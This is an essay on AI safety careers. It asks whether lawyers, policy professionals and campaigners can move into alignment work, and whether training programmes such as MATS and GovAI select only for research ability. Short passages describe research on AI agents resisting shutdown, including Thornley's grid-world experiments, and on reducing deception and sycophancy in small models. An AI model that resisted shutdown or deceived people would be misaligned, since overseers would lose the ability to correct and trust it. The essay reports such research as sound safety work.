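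How much technical knowledge a manager needs also depends on the job. Cameron Holmes, whose role at MATS focuses on managing people, says deep technical knowledge "isn't essential" for it. He does need to understand the field broadly enough to see where each project fits. A policy professional could probably learn that much by reading and talking to researchers, without learning to do the research.

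### What the argument leaves out

The two commenters were talking about managers, so even if they are right, it doesn't follow that researchers make good lobbyists. The hiring manager also held the researcher to a lower standard than the MBA. The researcher only had to become "adequate" at managing people, while the MBA had to make good technical decisions.

Political knowledge can take years to acquire too. An alignment team can let a researcher practise leadership by giving them two juniors to supervise, but it can't give them five years of dealing with the same Senate committee. Technical work is harder to enter, probably because beginners are less useful while they learn. A new congressional staffer can answer letters and take notes from the first week, and meets the right people by doing so. Until recently, someone who couldn't program could contribute almost nothing to a machine-learning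 experiment.

The mathematician also pointed out that 90% of people don't have a maths A-level, the exam taken in England at about 18. But people in policy aren't a random sample of the population. An economist at a finance ministry has probably studied more statistics than some software engineers, and would start well ahead of a campaigner with a literature degree.

Some of the barrier may be prejudice. In a comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, someone with more than 20 years in public health wrote that several people had told them former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI work. The commenter replied that public health staff constantly make decisions with too little information. In another discussion, an experienced leader from a different sector recalled a hiring manager more or less saying that someone who wasn't technical wouldn't be wanted in the biggest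 strategic decisions. The manager may have been right about that job, but an employer who always rejects such candidates won't find out when that judgment is wrong.

### Trying research first

In an older exchange about career choice, someone planning a career in AI governance suggested that it might be easier to start in technical research and switch to policy than to do the reverse. Heim similarly thinks that technical subjects are easier to learn before governance.

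The person they were talking to, who knew the policy world, was less keen. A graduate degree in computer science can help in a policy career, but three months of studying alignment alone won't, and it may hurt if it leaves a strange gap on a CV. A technical job at a mainstream organisation sometimes helps, but this person thought it didn't help often enough to justify the time for most people. Someone who already expects to prefer policy would make better use of those years in a government office.

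*The Case for Non-Technical AI Safety/Alignment Growth & Funding* (2022) was written by someone with a degree in AI followed by a doctorate in law. The doctoral research was about AI in criminal evidence, much of it deeply flawed. The author was excited at first, because they knew how to fix the systems technically. Then they talked to the people involved, who also knew how to fix them, but unsafe systems were faster and cheaper to build. The technical degree helped the author see the flaws, but they learned why nobody had fixed them through work outside computer science. The essay also argues that law changes in tiny steps over decades, so legal work on AI can't wait until the technical problems are solved. If so, sending future lawyers through a research job first would delay work that needs to start now.

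### People who have made the move

Aaron Scher of MIRI went from a psychology degree to alignment research in about a year, although he was a new graduate. OpenAI and Anthropic apparently care more about what people can do than what they studied, and don't always require a formal qualification. Someone who had worked at DeepMind knew of people without an undergraduate degree whom the two companies had hired.

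Amanda Askell went from policy to alignment. She has a doctorate in philosophy and worked on policy at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, where she has led work on the character of the Claude models. She is an exception to the rule that people move only from alignment to policy, but an unusual one, because her policy job was inside an AI company, among machine-learning researchers.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, took a different route, keeping to a philosophical problem and finding technical collaborators. He took part in the Center for AI Safety's 2023 fellowship for philosophers, and he studied how to build an AI agent that pursues its goals competently but doesn't resist being switched off. He proposed training agents to have no preference between running for a longer and a shorter time, so that they wouldn't go out of their way to prevent or cause a shutdown. In 2024 he and four co-authors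 tried this on simple agents in small grid worlds, with a reward that shrank if an agent kept choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to vary the length while still pursuing their goals effectively. They were far simpler than modern AI agents, but this was alignment research, and its central idea came from philosophy.

None of these people came from campaigning, and all of them succeeded. Their cases show that the move is possible, but not that a typical lawyer or policy analyst could make it.

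### Where training in law or philosophy helps

Some alignment work depends on deciding what an AI system ought to do. In one training method, the model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it, and developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Somebody has to write those principles and work out what should happen when two of them conflict, for instance when an honest answer would reveal a stranger's medical history. Lawyers and philosophers have practice at this, but they would still need a machine-learning researcher to find out whether the training had worked.

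Lawyers can also help develop proposals for AI agents that follow the law, which the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe has championed. Such an agent should refuse to break the law even when its user tells it to. A lawyer can say how certain the agent should be that an action is illegal before refusing, or which law applies if the user is in one country and the victim in another. They can also write hard test cases. An engineer can't easily do this legal work, but is still needed to train the agent.

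There are probably few full-time jobs writing principles for AI models. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and each needs a few people for this work, compared with dozens or hundreds to run experiments.

### What one programme rewards

MATS's selection process gives some idea of how an outsider would fare when applying to do ordinary alignment research. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, an unsigned MATS analysis of admissions for summer 2026, sets out the scoring formula for the empirical track, where fellows mostly run experiments. Research skills count for 50% of the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Half of the technical part is machine-learning engineering, 30% is software engineering and 20% is maths. Maths therefore makes up only 7% of the total (0.35 × 0.20), which is some evidence against the view that it is the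 main barrier to entry.

Experience in the wrong field lowers an applicant's score more. The programme multiplies the research score by 0.85 if the applicant's experience is in an adjacent area and by 0.60 if it is in a distant one. The table uses invented marks out of five to compare a lawyer who has an excellent research record with an average computer science graduate.

| Applicant | Research | Technical | Soft skills | Multiplier | Total |
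|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science graduate | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 3.35 |
| Lawyer | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.60 | 2.60 |
| Lawyer who learns to program fairly well | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 | 3.30 |
| Lawyer who does equally good research on AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1.00 | 3.60 |

With these marks, the lawyer gains more from doing relevant research than from learning to program, and scores higher than the graduate only in the last row. But the lawyer would find it hard to do empirical research on AI without learning to program. The formula doesn't apply to MATS's theory, technical governance, and policy and strategy tracks, where a lawyer or philosopher might do better.

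A high score also doesn't reliably predict that a mentor will want someone. If one applicant made it onto a mentor's ranking and another didn't, the ranked applicant had the higher score about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A separate test of research taste, in which applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction, did about as well at 63%. Results on the two were almost uncorrelated (0.03). This suggests that judgment about research isn't simply a by-product of technical experience, which might encourage outsiders. However, nearly everyone who took the taste test had already passed a technical screen, so the analysis can't show how well lawyers would have done.

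### What AI tools change

AI agents can now write the code and run the experiments, the parts of alignment research that most obviously kept outsiders away. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner built a team of agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small models. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained the model for about half an hour and used the score to choose what to try next. They could continue for up to 48 hours.

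Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* also compared the agents with 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and up to eight hours to propose a method. The people covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the people, because they couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

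A lawyer with access to such a system could run a project that would recently have required an engineer, but it is less clear what the lawyer would add. Chen and colleagues also gave some of the agents a starting idea from one of the experienced researchers. These agents did no better than those that chose their own direction, so a newcomer's suggestion probably wouldn't help either.

People still had to choose or build the tests that the agents were trying to pass, and outsiders may be able to help with this. For example, one of the ten failures was revealing or acting on personal information when the model shouldn't, and a privacy lawyer knows a great deal about when it shouldn't. It is also useful to have several good tests of the same failure, written from different points of view, because agents that optimised for a single benchmark didn't find methods that worked more generally.

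AI tools help less with choosing what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two safety research proposals, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models scored close to chance. A newcomer who asks a model which project to pursue will therefore get poor advice and may not be able to tell.

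The hiring manager thought an MBA couldn't learn this kind of judgment, and it still seems to be valuable. Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in 2026 that demand was shifting from machine-learning research towards software engineering, but that conceptual ability and research taste still mattered. Employers similarly told MATS that they expected automation to favour experienced staff.

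Experts don't judge proposals very consistently, though. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. The 77% figure comes from pairs with a wide gap in scores, rated by people who had discussed them and felt confident. A commenter on *TASTE* worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion.

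The study did not test how lawyers, policy analysts or campaigners would judge the same proposals, though such a test would cost little. If they agreed with the researchers about half the time, that would support the hiring manager's view. If a few months of reading and discussion raised their agreement to nearly 77%, the judgment that technical teams find scarce would be easier to teach than the hiring manager believes, and AI agents could do much of the programming.

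## Do training programmes divide one pool of newcomers or recruit from two?

AI safety training programmes recruit mostly from two groups. Some look for machine-learning researchers and others for people who can study or make policy, and few people seem to move from one kind to the other. Hardly any look for lobbyists or campaigners.

### From a course to a job

Someone who wants to do technical research has a fairly clear path. *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers* (Topaz, agucova and Bates, 2026) traces it from BlueDot's introductory course to ARENA, which teaches machine-learning engineering, and then to SPAR, where newcomers work part-time on a mentor's project. The path then leads to a fellowship such as MATS, which pays a stipend for a few months, and then to a junior research job.

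People now seem to get through these steps faster. Kairos, which runs SPAR, used to think its most promising participants needed one to three years to have any impact. It now estimates five to nine months, mainly because people feel more urgency to start direct work.

Fellowships have become much harder to get into. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis on a site separate from the programme's own, reports that 126 of 2,203 applicants (5.7%) received offers in summer 2026. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the acceptance rates of many other fellowships below 3%.

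SPAR is easier to get into but still selective. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) reports an acceptance rate of about 18% for one recent round. Every project initially rejected yeedrag. Two mentors then wrote to ask what had happened, which revealed a misunderstanding about how selection worked, and yeedrag was admitted. Other good applicants have presumably been rejected because of similar misunderstandings that nobody noticed.

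In summer 2026, MATS mentors put 15% of returning applicants on their rankings, compared with 6% of first-time applicants, according to MATS's *10.0 process & design questions*, part of the same unsigned analysis. The returning applicants had probably gained experience since they last applied.

### Counting the fellows

Topaz and colleagues expect about 20 research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, and seven non-research programmes to produce about 300. Zurek separately guesses that 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for governance and policy, with fellows numbering in the mid-hundreds.

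These figures overlap because Topaz and colleagues sort programmes by whether fellows do research, while Zurek's governance figure is based on the programme's subject. Topaz and colleagues list the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, as research programmes, although neither trains alignment researchers. Of the seven non-research programmes, Horizon prepares people for US policy jobs, Talos prepares them for EU ones, and the others cover journalism, communications, founding organisations and running university groups. Zurek doesn't list the governance programmes, so the last column below is partly a guess.

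| Example | In the 2,000–2,500 research fellows? | In the 300 non-research fellows? | In the mid-hundreds for governance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellow running experiments on models | Yes | No | No |
| GovAI research fellow | Yes | No | Yes |
| Horizon fellow | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tarbell fellow in AI journalism | No | Yes | Probably not |

So 300 is too low a count of people training for policy, and 2,000 to 2,500 is too high a count of those training for technical research. Adding Zurek's figure to either of the others would count some fellows twice.

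The research total is also surprisingly large for the number of jobs. McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time equivalents in the whole field in 2025. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* suggests that around 80% of fellowship alumni still work in AI safety, and MATS reports 75% for its pre-2026 alumni. If 80% of 2,000 fellows found such work, the field would gain 1,600 people in a year, more than McAleese's total.

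The field is growing quickly, and McAleese probably missed people, but the 80% figure still seems unlikely to apply to every programme. The 2,000 to 2,500 include people on short or part-time programmes, and some people do more than one. Clay looked only at later-stage fellowships, found alumni through LinkedIn, and judged fairly quickly, without a formal definition, who still worked in the field.

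### Clay's argument about second-best skills

Christopher Clay, who compiled those figures, also wrote the 2025 post about the researcher and the MBA. He had finished a selective fellowship for people about to enter university and expected to find the next step easily, but he spent six months applying to other fellowships without success.

Clay concluded that AI safety selects people for research and then gives many of them other work. Only three of the more than 20 full-time fellowships he knew of were for non-researchers, and each accepted at most 2% of applicants. People who get into a research fellowship tend to stay in the field, and employers see the fellowship as evidence of commitment. Some of them later move into policy, advocacy or management, where they probably use their second-best skill. A rejected applicant who would have made an excellent lobbyist may conclude that research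 is the only way in and give up.

He supported this with his own conversations and the survey of 25 leaders that ranked leadership and policy skills highly. He had spent about 30 hours on the subject and rated his confidence in most of the argument as medium.

Topaz and colleagues agree that the programmes favour research, but report that fellows rarely move into non-research roles. That seems to contradict Clay, who thinks many people in policy and advocacy started as research fellows. Both could be right, because there are many more fellows than advocates. If just 3% of 2,000 fellows became advocates, that would be 60 people, slightly more than the 55.75 advocates Green-Lowe counted in the US.

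### A simple test of the argument

A programme that selects for research ability may turn away strong advocates. Suppose it admits the 50 best researchers from 1,000 newcomers. How many of the 50 best advocates it also admits depends on the correlation between the two abilities. At a correlation of 0, research ability doesn't help predict advocacy ability, and at a correlation of 1, both abilities rank the newcomers in the same order. The calculation assumes that both abilities follow a bell curve.

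| Correlation | Share of the 50 best researchers who are also among the 50 best advocates | Best advocates the programme misses | Typical admitted researcher is a better advocate than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 47 or 48 | 50% of newcomers |
| 0.3 | about 14% | 43 | about 73% |
| 0.5 | about 24% | 38 | about 85% |

Nobody knows how ability in technical research correlates with ability in policy advocacy. Intelligence and hard work help with both, which should make the correlation positive, but if Green-Lowe is right about temperament, the habits that suit people to research may make them worse lobbyists.

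Even at 0.5, the programme misses three-quarters of the best advocates. This supports Clay's main point that a research test is a poor way to find them.

His claim about second-best skills follows almost automatically when a programme selects for one skill. Among the 50 admitted researchers, about 97% would rank higher for research than for advocacy if the abilities were unrelated, and about 88% would at a correlation of 0.5. They could still be good at advocacy. At a correlation of 0.5, the typical admitted researcher would be a good advocate, though few would be outstanding.

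Clay also thinks it reasonable to expect that someone who is better than 94% of people at research, and just misses a fellowship, could be better than 99% at government or advocacy work. The chance of this for any particular person is only 1% if the two abilities are unrelated, and still under 4% if their correlation is 0.5. But the programmes reject thousands of people, so some of them probably fit this description. A programme would have to test applicants' advocacy skills to find them.

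The model treats researchers who go into advocacy as a random selection from the 50, but those who choose to move are probably better at advocacy than the table suggests.

### Two replies to Clay

One commenter replied that people already put quite a lot of effort into training for government and policy, which seems right. *How to Properly Reject AI Safety Fellowship Applicants*, a guide to where unsuccessful applicants should go next, sorts programmes into technical, policy and generalist columns. The policy column has its own stages, with GovAI and Talos in the middle one and Horizon, RAND and TechCongress in the most competitive. Its author admits that the placements are partly based on feeling.

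Clay's count of three non-research fellowships understates how much policy training exists, because a governance research fellowship can also lead to a policy job. This objection is weaker for advocacy, because none of the seven non-research programmes seems to exist mainly to train lobbyists or political campaigners. Horizon and Talos lead to policy jobs, and Frame trains communicators.

The hiring manager who preferred the researcher to the MBA, replying to a different part of the argument, said they do look for candidates who will put the team's mission first. But the manager said this standard isn't high and found it hard to imagine a committed candidate not meeting it. They had hired at least four people who looked less committed to effective altruism than either of Clay's two applicants.

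The same manager said a fellowship also helps because employers know what MATS is and what doing well there looks like. Two or three of those four hires might never have got an interview if the person reading their CVs hadn't happened to recognise what was unusual about them. So employers may favour former fellows because their records are easier to judge, which would disadvantage an outsider just as much.

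Topaz and colleagues report that non-research vacancies often attract hundreds of applications but no more than five people with enough commitment, knowledge of AI safety and general competence. This isn't a neutral estimate, because they were announcing a programme to train such people and drew on their own experience and anecdotes from other organisations. Still, if commitment is a core requirement for them, not every employer sets the bar as low as the hiring manager does.

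### How the programmes choose

GovAI runs two three-month fellowships side by side in London. Both pay £12,000 and select fellows through a written application, an automated test of abstract reasoning, a paid work test and an interview. They differ mainly in what fellows do and in the backgrounds they suit.

| Programme | Whom it looks for | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI research track | People with research or policy experience, from fields such as economics, political science and computer science | Research on a governance question of their choice |
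| GovAI applied track | People in communications, policy, advocacy or operations, and researchers who want to change | Projects such as running events or writing policy memos |
| Horizon | People who want US policy jobs | Placements in Washington |
| Talos | People who want EU policy jobs | Training that leads to placements |
| ML4Good's governance course | People who don't want to be researchers | A non-technical version of its bootcamp |
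| Generator Residency | Generalists, such as future managers and founders | Their own projects, or work for an existing organisation |

GovAI's applied track comes closest to recruiting from a separate pool. The *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* asks for excellence in the applicant's own area of expertise, which could be fundraising or issue advocacy. The *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* asks for clearly written, even-handed research. A good campaigner might have trouble being even-handed, since much of the job is arguing for one side. But the applied track still requires a campaigner to do well on the abstract reasoning test, and it is unclear how well that test predicts success in advocacy.

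GovAI runs a fellowship in Washington that also accepts experienced professionals from neighbouring fields and emphasises working with both political parties. Its fellows do research projects, so it would be a better fit for a former congressional aide who likes writing than for one who likes negotiating.

One of the people behind ML4Good's governance course agreed with Clay's assessment and said that was why they had made a version of the programme that no longer targeted would-be researchers.

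The Generator Residency, which Kairos and Constellation launched in Berkeley in summer 2026, tests people by giving them a project. *What 27 AI Safety Generalists Are Building This Summer* describes the first group's work. Chanden Climaco looked for advocates directly, inviting 40 of the world's best debaters to a weekend of talks on AI safety and encouraging organisations to hire them. However, winning debates is a different skill from persuading a committee chair over several months. Manon Kempermann and Damin Curtis started with technical people instead, and planned an eight-day course in Washington for 15 who were interested in AI policy.

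Topaz and colleagues hoped that within 12 months most residents looking for work would have a full-time job at an organisation doing valuable work. It is too early to know whether they will.

### Who applies to both

MATS also recruits for policy, and encourages applications from policy professionals who write well and know how government works. Applicants could choose several tracks. In summer 2026, 1,683 people chose the empirical track, 445 chose policy and strategy, and 373 chose technical governance.

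The two governance tracks attracted 584 different people, so 234 must have ticked both. Only 520 of the 2,203 applicants left the empirical track unticked, so at least 64 of the 584 governance applicants (11%) also applied for empirical research. The real number could be much higher.

MATS judges ability differently for technical and governance applicants. According to MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?*, reviewers mark governance applicants on analytical communication instead of technical execution, and consider how relevant their experience is to policy as well as to technical work. An engineer who writes badly could therefore do well on the technical track and poorly on the governance track.

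Research ability still matters most for the governance tracks. Applicants ranked by a mentor had a higher research mark than unranked ones about 79% of the time, compared with 66% for analytical communication and 61% for soft skills. Mentors ranked none of the 91 applicants with low research marks. This is reasonable for a research programme like MATS, but it fits Clay's argument. A brilliant lobbyist with no interest in research probably wouldn't get in, even through the policy track.

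MATS found a similar pattern in references. Mentors were more likely to rank applicants who had a reference from an AI safety organisation, while applicants with references from government, policy or other industries tended to do worse. This doesn't prove bias, because most applicants wanted to do empirical research, and a referee from government usually can't say much about how well someone trains models.

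### Where alumni go

Clay's data on 647 alumni of nine fellowships offer some evidence of how often people cross over. Of these alumni, 139 had done at least one other fellowship. He counted how many people had done both programmes in each pair and listed the ten pairs with the most. On the technical side, MATS shared 13 alumni with SPAR and seven with ARENA. On the governance side, GovAI shared 13 with ERA, nine with IAPS and seven with Talos.

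MATS and GovAI, the two largest programmes in the data, aren't listed as a pair. If the list is complete, at most four people did both, although Clay found 218 MATS alumni and 118 GovAI alumni. The clearest link between the technical and governance sides is the four people who did both MATS and Talos. Six more did both MATS and ERA, but ERA trains people for both technical and governance work, so some of the six may not have changed fields. The same caveat applies to MATS, which has also had governance fellows.

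This suggests that most people have chosen between technical and policy work by the time they start a fellowship. It doesn't show that they would be bad at the other kind of work. Clay also couldn't see everyone who moved. A technical fellow who took a job in a ministry without doing a second fellowship wouldn't count as a link, and the data leave out Horizon, which would be one of the best places to look for researchers going into government.

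Some recent fellows did move between technical and policy work. Severin Field, one of IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, has a master's degree in computer science, wrote a thesis on the internal workings of language models and had just finished MATS. His policy interests include export controls and the security of AI systems, where that background should help. Fabio Garcia, a senior fellow in the same group, is a Marine Corps pilot who had also built AI workflows for military procurement. In the other direction, ERA's *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* lists Girish Gupta as a technical fellow after ten years in investigative journalism, though Gupta also has a background in theoretical physics.

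### Entering in mid-career

Most of these programmes suit a 23-year-old better than a lawyer with children and a mortgage. In 2026 a small project interviewed 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter AI safety, along with seven people who ran organisations or helped them find staff. The professionals came from fields including law, policy, government and communications. Thirteen people, with an average of 15 years' experience, said that moving into AI safety was the most complicated career change they had made.

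Nine of them didn't know which parts of their record mattered to employers, and three organisations said they struggled to judge credentials from outside the field. Five people on the hiring side described questions that were meant to assess values but tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended or whether they knew the vocabulary. A government lawyer who cared deeply about AI risk could still do badly on these questions.

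The process could also be very slow. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including a work trial and two work tests that took eight hours in total. They would have expected less in other industries, even for a more senior job. At least three of the professionals had left stable, well-paid work to attempt the change. Seven came to feel they could no longer keep investing in it, and five had started building something of their own.

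Employers had reasons to be careful. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and some applicants couldn't talk about the experience on their CVs. Another found that people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. But one employer routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready for the next stage, so outside applicants can't all have been unsuitable.

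The interviewers found many of the professionals through an earlier article about problems with hiring, which probably attracted people who were having a hard time. They didn't separate those who had found work from those still looking, or report results by profession. Their findings are better evidence of how difficult it is to get in than of whether a lawyer or a campaigner would do the job well.

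In an earlier round of interviews with AI safety organisations, several participants said that a capable senior professional could learn within weeks enough about the field for most operations and management roles, whereas professional judgment and outside contacts take years to build. One commenter with some experience of running an AI safety group doubted this, and thought these professionals would need a lot of individual mentoring that nobody currently provides. If the participants are right, employers would do better to hire experienced people and teach them about AI than to hire committed beginners and wait ten years for them to gain experience.

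Nobody knows how many such people would apply, but two of the professionals, one from government and one from international policy, knew groups of colleagues considering the same move. A third suggested copying the former US Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates in any subject took one national test of writing and analysis, every federal agency recognised the result, and those who passed got two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. AI safety has no single employer that could offer this, though several organisations could agree to accept the same test. For now it has smaller efforts like the Lateral Workshop, a three-day introduction to the field for experienced professionals that two Generator residents planned for September 2026.
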